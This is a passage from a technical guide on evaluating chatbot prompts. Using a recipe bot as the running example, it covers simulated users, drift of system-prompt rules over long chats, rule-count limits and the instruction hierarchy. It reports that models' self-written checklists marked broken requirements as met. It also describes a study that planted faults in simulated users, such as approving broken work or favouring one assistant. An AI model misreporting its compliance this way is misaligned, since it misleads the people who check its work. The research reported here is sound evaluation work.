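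They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the chatbot succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over six levels of task difficulty, was also larger for the second group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

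The simulator also misjudged difficulty. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because GPT-4o would fail some tasks five times by chance. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the real rate was only 39%. Chance is a poor explanation for that drop, since the simulated average over all the shopping tasks was about 68% and chance would tend to move the real rate up towards that average.

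Tests with simulated users and tests with people also suggest different repairs. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the chatbot alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began when the user misunderstood the task or did only part of it. An author who relies on simulated cooks may therefore spend a lot of time fixing the bot's mistakes and never notice that real cooks confirm steps they haven't finished.

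### Better simulators, and how to check them

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for simulated users. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o was given little more than the task, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of the person it was playing, including their knowledge, message length and way of giving feedback. Simulating users this way cost less than 3% as much as using people.

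These results are compatible with the less favourable ones because a correlation shows whether the simulated users put the assistants in roughly the right order. The order can be right even if every assistant looks 14 points better than it is. The correlations also compare averages over 27 groups of conversations, so they are less informative about any single conversation. The profiles came from real conversations, so a developer needs some of those to use the method.

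For the recipe bot, simulated cooks are therefore more useful for choosing between two prompts than for estimating R. They can still lead to the wrong choice if the prompts differ mainly in how they treat impatient cooks and no simulated cook is impatient.

Faults in a simulated user can be hard to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulated user, then tested four existing evaluation methods on it. For example, they told it to approve broken work, favour one assistant, stop early or pursue a different goal. SimulatorArena's measures detected six of the faults, and the behavioural index from the study with 451 people detected none. None of the four methods detected the favouritism, although it changed the ranking of the assistants.

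The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, which is less surprising because they designed it after studying these failures. It was much better at detecting a fault on average than at identifying individual bad conversations. With a threshold that let through only 5% of the faulty conversations, its best measure kept only 10% of the normal ones.

Some unaltered simulated users made the same kinds of mistake. One wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Another simulated user was supposed to represent someone making videos about alternate history, but switched to internet mysteries and carried on happily. The equivalent in a test of the recipe bot would be a simulated cook who types "got it" whatever the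 bot does.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The one from SimulatorArena was best at ranking assistants, one built on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to how people behave as a group, and one built on GPT-5.6 Terra was best at preserving each person's goals and style. For an author comparing prompts, a simulator's ability to rank assistants matters most, while an author looking for new kinds of failure probably needs simulated cooks who behave like particular people.

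### Testing with real people

Testing with real people is the best way to learn how people will respond to a chatbot, but a handful of conversations can easily mislead. In *Exploring The Design of Prompts For Applying GPT-3 based Chatbots*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2022) asked how well the first one to five conversations with a chatbot represent the next 100 or 500. They built a GPT-3 chatbot to help people manage their mood and had 945 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, talk to it for five minutes each.

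The arithmetic for runs without a failure also gives part of the answer. The table below lists the chance that a problem turns up at least once.

| Conversations affected | In 5 conversations | In 100 conversations | In 500 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 67% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% | 99% |

So five good conversations are only weak evidence that a prompt is free of even fairly common problems. The table's figures also apply only if the five are a random sample, but the first people to try a chatbot are often its author and the author's friends, who know what it is supposed to do.

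Kumar and colleagues learned more from the same number of participants by varying several parts of the prompt at once. Each prompt made the bot either a coach or a friend and gave it one of three aims and one of three descriptions of its manner, for 18 prompts in all. After the researchers excluded 114 people who had given the same answer to questions with opposite meanings, 831 remained, or about 46 per prompt. But they could compare everyone who had a coach with everyone who had a friend, roughly 415 people in each group, because the aims and manners varied equally in both. The 24 conversations for the recipe bot use the same idea, but vary the cook instead of the prompt.

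The 114 exclusions are a reminder that paid testers are not quite like real users. Someone paid to chat for five minutes has little reason to get annoyed and leave. A tester who only pretends to cook won't have sticky hands or a pan that is starting to smoke, so it is worth paying the recipe bot's testers to make the pancakes while they chat.

One tester per situation isn't enough. In SimulatorArena's data, 34 pairs of people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of those pairs only one person reached the right answer. In 78.5% of the equivalent pairs for document tasks, the two people rated the assistant differently. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on SimulatorArena's 909 conversations, or roughly $11 each, so repeating every test with people after each edit would quickly become expensive.

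As a compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing systems widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the systems rank differently in the two tests, the result with people is the one to trust, provided enough people took part.

### A test set for the recipe bot

Suppose the recipe bot's author has 400 stored conversations from a trial of the first draft and enough money for 20 testers. The author could assemble this set:

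| Part | Size | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 40 stored histories, five new replies to each | 20 histories that end with a good reply and 20 that end with a bad one |
| Scripts | 24 conversations, three runs each | Every value of the five features |
| Simulated cooks | 60 conversations | 20 profiles, three recipes each |
| People | 20 conversations | Testers cooking at home, with varied backgrounds and experience |

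One script might have a terse beginner making bread. The cook's messages are "bread pls", "ok", "done", "whats proving", "can u just send all of it" and "ok next". The fourth message tests whether the bot answers a question and stays on the same step. In the fifth, the cook asks for the whole list, which the prompt allows, and the sixth tests whether the bot then goes back to giving one ingredient at a time.

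The author bases the simulated cooks' profiles on stored conversations with 20 different people. A profile might describe a cook who writes fewer than eight words at a time, never says thank you and mentions a nut allergy only when nuts come up. The simulator also needs a description of the cook's kitchen, including which ingredients have run out, or the simulated cook will agree to everything the chatbot suggests.

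Before trusting the simulated cooks, the author can test them with a deliberately bad prompt that tells the bot to recite the whole recipe at once and skip any questions. If the cooks are as content with that bot as with the real one, their reactions can't be used to judge quality, but the author could still use the cooks to produce varied conversations for a separate grader. It also helps to compare the length of their messages with that of the stored ones, because simulated users often write too much and the check takes one line of code.

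The set contains more difficult situations than real life does, so its plain average would make the bot look worse than it is. Suppose that the author has tested equal numbers of replies to the three kinds of cook's message, with pass rates of 96% after a confirmation, 84% after a question and 60% after a request for the whole list. The plain average is 80%. If the stored conversations contain these messages in proportions of 70%, 20% and 10%, the estimate of R is

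0.7 × 96% + 0.2 × 84% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%.

Those proportions come from conversations with the old prompt, so the author should update them after people have used the new one for a while. The 60% deserves attention in any case, because one message in ten is enough to annoy a lot of cooks.

An author who keeps editing the prompt until it passes these conversations will end up with a prompt fitted to them. The author can set aside a third of the scripts and profiles and run them only when the prompt seems finished. Similarly, EUDAIMONIA keeps its 229 conversations private so that nobody can tune a model to them.

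The 20 testers come last, after the cheaper tests have caught the obvious problems. Together, they have an 88% chance of revealing a problem that affects one cook in ten, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. If a tester does something that none of the scripts or simulated cooks did, such as photographing the batter and asking whether it looks right, the author can add it to the next set of scripts.

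## Testing whether instructions last through long conversations

The longest scripts in the recipe bot's test set have twelve exchanges. A cook who is making a layer cake with fifteen ingredients and asks a few side questions will need about twice as many, and the bot should give one ingredient at a time throughout. Ordinary test results don't show clearly whether an instruction weakens over a chat that long, because the cook's later messages differ from the earlier ones. If the bot does worse at its twentieth reply, the cause may be the length of the chat or a harder question from the cook.

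### Two chatbots and a probe question

In 2024, Li and colleagues dealt with this by asking a chatbot the same kind of question at every point in a conversation. They had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." The copy playing the user opened with a stock question, such as what the other thought of celebrity culture, and the two talked for eight exchanges.

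The researchers then went back to each exchange, replaced the user's message with a probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and generated a new reply. A short program estimated the probability that this reply was in French. The probe never became part of the original conversation, so it couldn't influence later replies.

One study used 100 system prompts, each with a question to test whether the model was still following the prompt and a program to score the answer. In 200 conversations with random pairs of these prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 held up better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

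Li and colleagues also tested the bot with the probe for its partner's prompt. As the conversation went on, the bot increasingly followed the partner's instruction too, although it had read only the partner's messages and never the instruction itself. A bot told to speak French could therefore lose its French while picking up the cheerfulness of a partner told to be relentlessly cheerful.

Few real users write eight messages in a row in one exaggerated style, so this set-up is better for exposing drift than for estimating how often it happens. Both models are also long out of date, so the probing method is now much more useful than the results.

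### How much attention the system prompt gets

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. For every word piece the model generates, each of its many attention heads gives a weight to every piece of text so far, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n),

where t is the number of word pieces so far, n is the number in the system prompt, and α(t,i) is the weight on piece i.

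Li and colleagues plotted π(t), the share of attention on the system prompt, for one attention head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the bot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next reply. If the head weighted everything equally, π(t) would be n/t and would fall smoothly, so a system prompt of 100 pieces would get half of the attention after 200 pieces of text and 5% after 2,000. Their explanation for the uneven decline, derived for a simplified model, is that the bot's own words resemble what it has already read, while each user message brings in something new.

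They acknowledge that this is only a correlation between declining attention to the prompt and declining obedience to it. They also measured the two in different models, attention in LLaMA2-7B and drift in a larger model from the same family.

To test the idea, they developed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The weights on the rest of the conversation shrink to keep the total at 1, but the proportions within each part don't change. With split-softmax, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt better but lost some accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax improved prompt-following at least as much as two alternatives, one of which was repeating the system prompt.

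The result fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't settle much. Extra attention to an instruction would probably strengthen it whatever had weakened it.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, came closer to a causal test, using small open models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how much the model's internal state still depended on which prompt it had received. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the amount of text after the prompt, so ten times as much text left 20% to 28% of the difference. Increasing attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share of the model's attention stopped or reversed the decline.

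In multi-turn conversations, the same correction tended to make models follow instructions better. But a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from extra attention in general, not from undoing the decay. The correction also made models echo the instruction in their answers, so a recipe bot might keep announcing that it will give one ingredient at a time.

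Xiang warns that attention weights alone can mislead, because heads often put a lot of weight on the first word piece without getting any information about the prompt from it. Researchers also disagree about what causes the decay. Xiang attributes it to the growing amount of text, and *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) likewise describes attention to the prompt falling during a single long answer. Li and colleagues saw almost no fall within a reply and attributed the decay to the user's messages. If the amount of text matters most, thirty short exchanges about flour and milk may do less harm than ten long ones about nutrition.

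### Fifty exchanges on newer models

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found substantial drift in newer models. Eleven models were tested on 1,400 conversations of 50 exchanges each. A simulated user asked everyday questions and set rules that real people have given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." A model graded each reply, passing it only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

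| How the user gives the rules | Average fall in accuracy, first reply to last |
| --- | --- |
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Rules added or replaced at random points | 27% |

The 63% overstates the drift, because the last reply has to satisfy three rules and the first only one. If a model kept each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 51% without any drift. But once all three rules were in force, models did worse if they had received the rules one by one than if they had received them all at the start.

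Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, lost only 9% when rules changed at random points but 40% when rules accumulated. The other ten were open models. The test included none of the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

In some conversations, the user replaced the old rule with a new one every ten exchanges. Each time, accuracy returned to about its level at the first reply, even after 40 exchanges. Models can evidently still follow a new rule well late in a long chat, even though they follow an old one badly. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start, perhaps because the conversation now contained many replies written under other rules.

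Some of the models couldn't hold all 50 exchanges, so the software dropped the oldest messages, possibly including a rule given in the first message. Dropped messages can't explain the 27% fall in the random condition, where the rules in force were never more than 15 exchanges old.

The rules in *SEQUOR* come from the user, while the recipe bot's one-ingredient rule is in the system prompt, so the results may apply more closely to a cook who mentions a nut allergy and expects the bot to respect it an hour later.

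### Stating a rule and breaking it

When a bot stops following its rules, a tester can check whether it has forgotten them by asking what they are. Kruthof (2026) did this systematically in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, using a benchmark called DriftBench. Seven models each wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, and each brief had five to eight firm requirements. Over six messages, the user either wrote only "Continue." or kept asking for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component."

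After each of the first five replies, the software copied the conversation and asked the model there to restate the requirements. At the fifth check, every restatement that wasn't cut short by a length limit was accurate enough to pass. Yet many of the proposals departed from the requirements the models had just restated.

The share of pressured runs in which a model restated its instructions correctly but departed from them depends heavily on the grader. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The graders scored proposals from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a departure. About 85% of the scores were 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter grader turned many passes into failures.

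In most of the failures under Opus, the proposal stretched a requirement rather than clearly breaking it. But human raters also found outright violations in 7.7% of the proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The two model graders roughly agreed on how much pressure lowered each model's score, so the drop is more certain than the scores themselves.

Some of these failures occurred in the first reply, before the model could drift. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from a requirement in 42.1% of its proposals at the first reply, 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth, so the initial failure rate was already nearly half the final one. Without a score for the first reply, a tester could think a rule lost its effect during the conversation when it had never worked well.

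Asking the bot to check its own work doesn't help much either. Kruthof prompted the models to include a checklist of requirements with the final proposal. In 282 cases where a grader found a departure from a requirement, the checklist covered that requirement 229 times. It was marked as met in 223 of those checklists and as broken in none.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (October 2026), Zhu and Yuan tested simpler rules on seven models. Each conversation had one rule that applied throughout, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. At a chosen turn, they made two copies of the conversation. One copy received the next ordinary question, and the other received a request to list the rules.

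Of 875 replies, 79 failed, and in 70 of those (88.6%) the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but that share was still 84.4% without it. Replies that kept the rule but answered the question badly also counted as failures, so some of the 79 may not have broken a rule. In a clearer case, GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product above $50 and later suggested headphones for $349.

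A model can also apply a rule to the obvious case and miss the others. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) built 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns for *Hy-MultiTurn*. In one, the user complains about cat hair on the couch, talks about unrelated things for dozens of turns, then asks for ten easy flowers to grow. Grok 4.5 accounted for the cat and for the fact that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them.

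Ye and colleagues attributed Grok's errors on such tasks to both missing knowledge and inconsistent use of the knowledge it had. A recipe bot could fail in the same way if it left out walnuts for a cook with a nut allergy but then suggested marzipan, which contains almonds. Asking the bot "do you remember my allergy?" wouldn't reveal this failure.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 22 model configurations in the study, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. That score doesn't measure drift, because the researchers chose difficult tasks, some with more than a hundred items to check, and didn't report how the models did on short versions of those tasks.

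### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenged the idea that drift keeps getting worse. In one experiment, three open models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules: three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words. Meanwhile the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with the rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next word pieces with those of GPT-4.1 reading the same history. Their measure was

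D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)),

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for a continuation y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. D is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge.

Drift fluctuated around 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and around 17.5 for the 8B version, rather than continuing to grow. Dongre and colleagues concluded that drift settles at an equilibrium, with forces that reduce it when it gets too large. As evidence, they fitted the change in drift from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current drift, and found that b was negative, which puts the equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, giving an equilibrium of 14.8.

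But b would be close to −1 even without such a force. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The fit is therefore good evidence that D had no strong upward trend over eight turns, but it does little to show that anything pulled D back.

D could also stay flat while the pass rate fell, because GPT-4.1 read the tested model's earlier replies, and a bad history could make both models worse in the same way. In the paper's second experiment, the tested models played the customers in τ-bench, not the assistants, so the results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot keeps its instructions.

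Other studies also found stretches where scores stayed nearly level. The average score in Zhu and Yuan's test was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Flash-Lite's score in DriftBench dropped at the second message and then changed little, although by then most of its proposals departed from a requirement. *SEQUOR*'s conversations were much longer, and accuracy was clearly lower at the end. These findings are compatible if models differ and some of the decline comes late. Dongre and colleagues are probably right that performance doesn't have to collapse as a chat grows, but an eight-turn test can't show what happens after thirty turns.

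### Weighing the explanations

When a model breaks a rule in the system prompt, the weakest explanation is that it has forgotten the rule, meaning the rule is no longer available to it. The text is still there, and models can usually repeat it. A model that fails to repeat the rule may still have access to it. In one of Zhu and Yuan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a rule in one copy of the conversation and refused to state it in the other. Forgetting is more plausible for a detail that a user mentions in passing, and unavoidable if the software has deleted the message.

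Good recall doesn't rule out attention decay, though. A request to list the rules directs the model to them, so it could recall an instruction then and still give it too little weight when answering a question about oat milk. Attention decay also fits the recovery in *SEQUOR* when a new rule replaced an old one. It fits less well with Flash-Lite's sudden drop at the second message, because even the longest conversations in DriftBench used only 6.3% of the space available to the model.

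Attention decay alone would make a bot return to its ordinary behaviour. A bot that adopts its partner's cheerfulness must also be imitating the recent conversation. The two explanations are hard to separate because attention weights add up to 1, so any share the system prompt loses goes to the conversation.

Imitation can also help. In a further analysis, Ye and colleagues found that a model's earlier replies helped it keep details such as the cat, but also led it to reuse outdated values after the user had revised a price or a plan. A recipe bot that has given one ingredient at a time for twenty replies has twenty examples of its rule in the conversation. A rule about allergies hardly affects the replies until a dangerous ingredient comes up, so the bot has few examples to imitate, and the rule may be more fragile even though it matters more.

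Pressure from the user has the best experimental support as a cause of sudden failures. In DriftBench, asking for improvements lowered adherence by about a third of a point on the five-step scale compared with sending "Continue." the same number of times. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares the timing and content of reminders, mentions that training may reward models for socially desirable answers, which could make them more likely to give in. In one of Zhu and Yuan's conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote as a formal Victorian letter-writer for several turns, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point!"

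User pressure affects some models more than others. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed under the same requests that made Llama 3.3 70B stray from its instructions. Giving in isn't always wrong, because a user can have good reasons for a request that conflicts with the developer's instructions.

Some failures that look like drift may happen because a rule is hard to follow, even when the model still remembers it. Zhu and Yuan tested six models on rules about numbers, formats and logic at turns 12, 30 and 50. At turn 50, the models could state every number rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved rules that required counting something within the reply, such as ending with an exact word count.

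Pressure from users and imitation of earlier text seem the most likely causes of trouble for the recipe bot. Cooks get impatient, and a single list of ingredients gives the bot a bad example to copy. Other causes seem less likely because the rule is easy to follow, the replies are short, and the system prompt never disappears.

### A drift test for the recipe bot

The author can adapt the methods of Li and colleagues and of Zhu and Yuan as follows:

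1. Run each conversation from the start, with the bot writing all its own replies and no probes in it.
2. At each reply to be tested, copy everything the bot has read so far, leaving out the cook's latest message.
3. On one copy, send a probe that calls for the rule, generate the reply and apply the check.
4. On a second copy, ask the bot to list its instructions.
5. Discard both copies and continue the original conversation.

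The copies also need to include any working notes the model keeps from earlier turns. The request to list the rules should appear only in the copies, because in the original conversation the model's answer would restate the rule and act as a reminder.

The probe should be about equally difficult at every point. "Done, what's next?" works as long as the recipe has several ingredients left, so the author needs a long recipe, such as the layer cake. A second probe could be "Can we start some waffles too?", for which the correct reply gives one waffle ingredient whether the cook asks at the second reply or the thirtieth. Comparing the results of the two probes is useful because starting a new dish might lead the model to apply the rule again when continuing the old one would not.

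The first three replies need testing because some failures come almost immediately. In DriftBench, a separate model grader classified some of the pressured runs as drifting. It placed the first sign of trouble by the second turn in 72% of those drifting runs and by the third in 95%. After that, testing the fifth, tenth, twentieth and thirtieth replies should be enough to show a gradual decline. The prompt's author can add a test just after anything unusual, such as a long side question or a request for the whole list.

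A test of twelve exchanges is too short if real conversations run longer. In a small pilot by Zhu and Yuan, GPT-5.4 scored 96% at turn 12, 92.5% at turn 20 and 82.5% at turn 50. Those figures are rough, with only 40 scenarios at the later turns, but a test that stopped at turn 12 would have missed the decline. A reasonable rule is to test somewhat past the length that 95% of stored conversations stay under. If that length is 25 exchanges, the test might run to 30.

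The amount of text should be realistic too, since it may matter as much as the number of exchanges. Thirty replies of at most 60 words total at most 1,800 words, which an ordinary assistant could write in a handful of answers. To see which matters more for this bot, the author could compare thirty short exchanges with ten longer ones that contain the same total amount of text.

The formula for comparing two prompts also gives the number of conversations needed to detect a drop in pass rate between the first reply and the thirtieth. Detecting a drop from 95% to 70% takes about 32 conversations. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% takes about 137, or about 100 if results for the two replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3.

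Half of the conversations should have a patient cook who just confirms each step, and half a cook who keeps saying things like "hurry up" without ever asking for the whole list. Even the patient version isn't perfectly neutral. Kruthof points out that "Continue." can itself encourage a model to elaborate, and the same may be true of "got it". Suppose the test gives these made-up results:

| Reply | Bot can state the rule | Pass rate, patient cook | Pass rate, impatient cook |
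| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Third | 100% | 96% | 84% |
| Tenth | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| Thirtieth | 99% | 86% | 71% |

The bot has two problems. Users' impatience lowers its score by about 12 points by the third reply, when the chat is still too short for much else to have gone wrong. The score drops another 9 to 11 points between the tenth and thirtieth replies for some other reason, even with patient cooks. A ten-exchange test with patient cooks would have missed both problems, and the column for stating the rule would have looked fine throughout.

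The author can investigate the later decline by taking the histories from the thirtieth reply, rewriting every earlier reply that broke the rule so that it names one ingredient, and sending the probe again. The cook's messages must still make sense after these changes. If the pass rate with patient cooks returns to about 95%, the bot was copying its own mistakes. If it stays near 86%, those mistakes weren't the main cause, and distance from the system prompt becomes a more likely explanation.

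## Testing prompts with many rules or with users who want something else

A prompt can also fail in the first reply, before drift or a bad example can affect the conversation. It may contain more rules than the model can follow at once, or the user may ask for something that one of the rules forbids. The recipe bot's draft has only a few rules and makes an exception for cooks who want the whole list, but prompts gain rules over time, and cooks will make other requests.

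### How many rules a model can keep at once

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set first word, a set closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words, so a program could check every rule. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (plain text, flowing prose, a table, and markdown, which marks headings and bullet points with symbols) and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model tried each combination 20 times, producing 960 replies per model and 4,800 in total.

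The table gives the share of replies that kept every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 80 rules, four replies out of 800 kept them all. At 120 and 160 rules, none of the 1,600 did.

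This is a strict measure, because one missing word fails the whole essay. Small failure rates add up over a long list of rules, as they do over a long conversation, but the models did worse than that alone predicts. If Sonnet 5 had kept each rule as reliably in a list of 40 as in a list of ten, it would have kept all 40 in about 77% of replies (0.938⁴), not 23.8%. So each rule became harder to keep as the list grew. The true effect may be larger, since the five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder, made up half of the short list and only an eighth of the longer one. But fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is an odd task, which probably explains some of the effect.

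No format was consistently best. Markdown and plain text usually differed by a point or two in the share of individual rules kept, though Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. Gemini was the big exception. At 40 rules, its share was 18.1 points lower when the rules were written as prose instead of plain text. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's notes on checking the rules. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share by 5 to 7 points for two models, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Prompt authors can't predict these effects, so they have to test format and placement on the model the bot will use.

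A chatbot's rules are mostly conditional, and few of them apply to any one reply. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* by adding one to 20 if-then instructions to the prompt of a real adventure-game chatbot. Each instruction required the bot to output a particular text under a particular condition, and a prepared user message then met that condition. The five models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, handled a few instructions, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number approached 20. For comparison, the real chatbot prompts in the same study averaged 5.1 rules that someone could mark pass or fail.

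### Where a rule stands and what it clashes with

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with rules closer to ordinary work. The models wrote marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts from 4,000 prompts, each with one to 20 rules drawn from a pool of 21. Nearly all the models did distinctly worse above 15 rules. Between seven and 15, the results fluctuated, apparently because the choice of rules mattered more than their number.

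Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list better, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better with later ones. The advantage of early rules may be partly due to list length, because results for an eighteenth rule, for example, can come only from lists of 18 or more, which are harder to follow. This bias works against late rules, so the finding that some models favour them is more convincing. Claude and Gemini also did very well on the nineteenth rule and abruptly worse on the twentieth, which nobody has explained.

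Following one rule sometimes made another harder to follow. For example, models that had to use given keywords were less likely to reach a target score for easy reading, presumably because the keywords were long. The recipe bot would have the same problem if its author added "explain why each step matters" to a prompt that limits replies to 60 words. Other rules were easy for one model and hard for another. The Llama models put the text into dashed lists at least 97% of the time, but a small DeepSeek model did so only 7% of the time.

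### What one more rule costs

People usually respond to a failure by adding a rule against it. Eliav's results let us roughly estimate how the new rule affects the existing ones.

Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of replies when given ten rules and in 75% when given 20. If the two halves of the longer list were equally hard and independent, the model followed all the rules in each half in √0.75, or 86.6%, of replies. Under those assumptions, adding ten rules lowered the rate for the original ten by about seven percentage points, or 0.7 points per added rule. The same calculation gives a drop of 1.3 points per added rule from 20 rules to 40.

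Suppose one reply in 200 goes wrong because a cook asks about high-altitude baking. A rule that fixes this completely gains half a percentage point but loses 0.7 elsewhere, so the bot gets slightly worse overall. A rule for a problem in 3% of replies would be well worth adding. The break-even point will differ for a recipe bot, especially if the new rule rarely applies, but a rare failure is a poor reason to add a permanent rule unless the failure is dangerous.

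The author is unlikely to notice the loss, because the altitude conversation now passes and detecting a drop of 0.7 points elsewhere would take about 20,000 independent runs per prompt. Detecting the combined damage from ten such repairs would take only about 260 runs per prompt. It therefore makes sense to occasionally compare the current prompt with the version from ten repairs ago, scoring both on the rules they share.

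A new rule may also contradict an old one. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different styles for the same field names. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. Someone who adds a correction at the bottom of a prompt and leaves the old line at the top may therefore see no change. The model probably won't point out the contradiction either. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one instruction of a pair mentioned the contradiction or hedged about it.

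### The priority of developer instructions

When a user's request contradicts the prompt, most models are supposed to follow the prompt, but nothing in the software enforces this. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a ranking, often called the instruction hierarchy, that places system messages above user messages. Companies train models to follow it, for example by showing them conversations in which the two conflict and the reply follows the system message. Mu and colleagues point out that this priority is therefore learned behaviour and can fail by accident.

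To test and strengthen this habit with prompts that people really use, they collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish their own versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a similar service. After filtering, they kept 1,850 for training and 14 for testing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the rules in each training prompt and write roughly five user messages that fitted the rules and five that clashed with them. One prompt describes Carlos the Duck, who may answer only with quacks and descriptions of what he is doing. The user asks Carlos his name in a fitting message and his views on geopolitics in a clashing one.

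The main test has 239 handwritten cases. In one, the prompt sets up an assistant for sales emails and rules out other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and wants a cold email to Tim Cook asking for help. GPT-4o explained that it was there for sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. A second test starts the conversation with finished examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. A third puts formatting rules in the system prompt and a task in the user's message, and the two don't conflict.

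| Llama 3.1 8B | Handwritten cases | Unrelated examples first | Formatting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 47.3% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Trained on good replies | 50.6% | 29.2% | 64.3% |
| Trained on good replies, then on pairs | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| As released, with guided decoding | 57.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

Training on good replies alone hardly helped, and it made the model much easier to distract. The large gains came from training on pairs of a better and a worse reply, probably because a pair also shows what breaking the rule looks like. With both kinds of training, this small model did slightly better than GPT-4o on the handwritten cases (65.3%) but was well behind o3-mini (83.3%), which reasons before it answers.

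Guided decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how the software picks each word piece. The software calculates the piece's log-probability with the system prompt in the input (ℓ₁) and without it (ℓ₀), then uses

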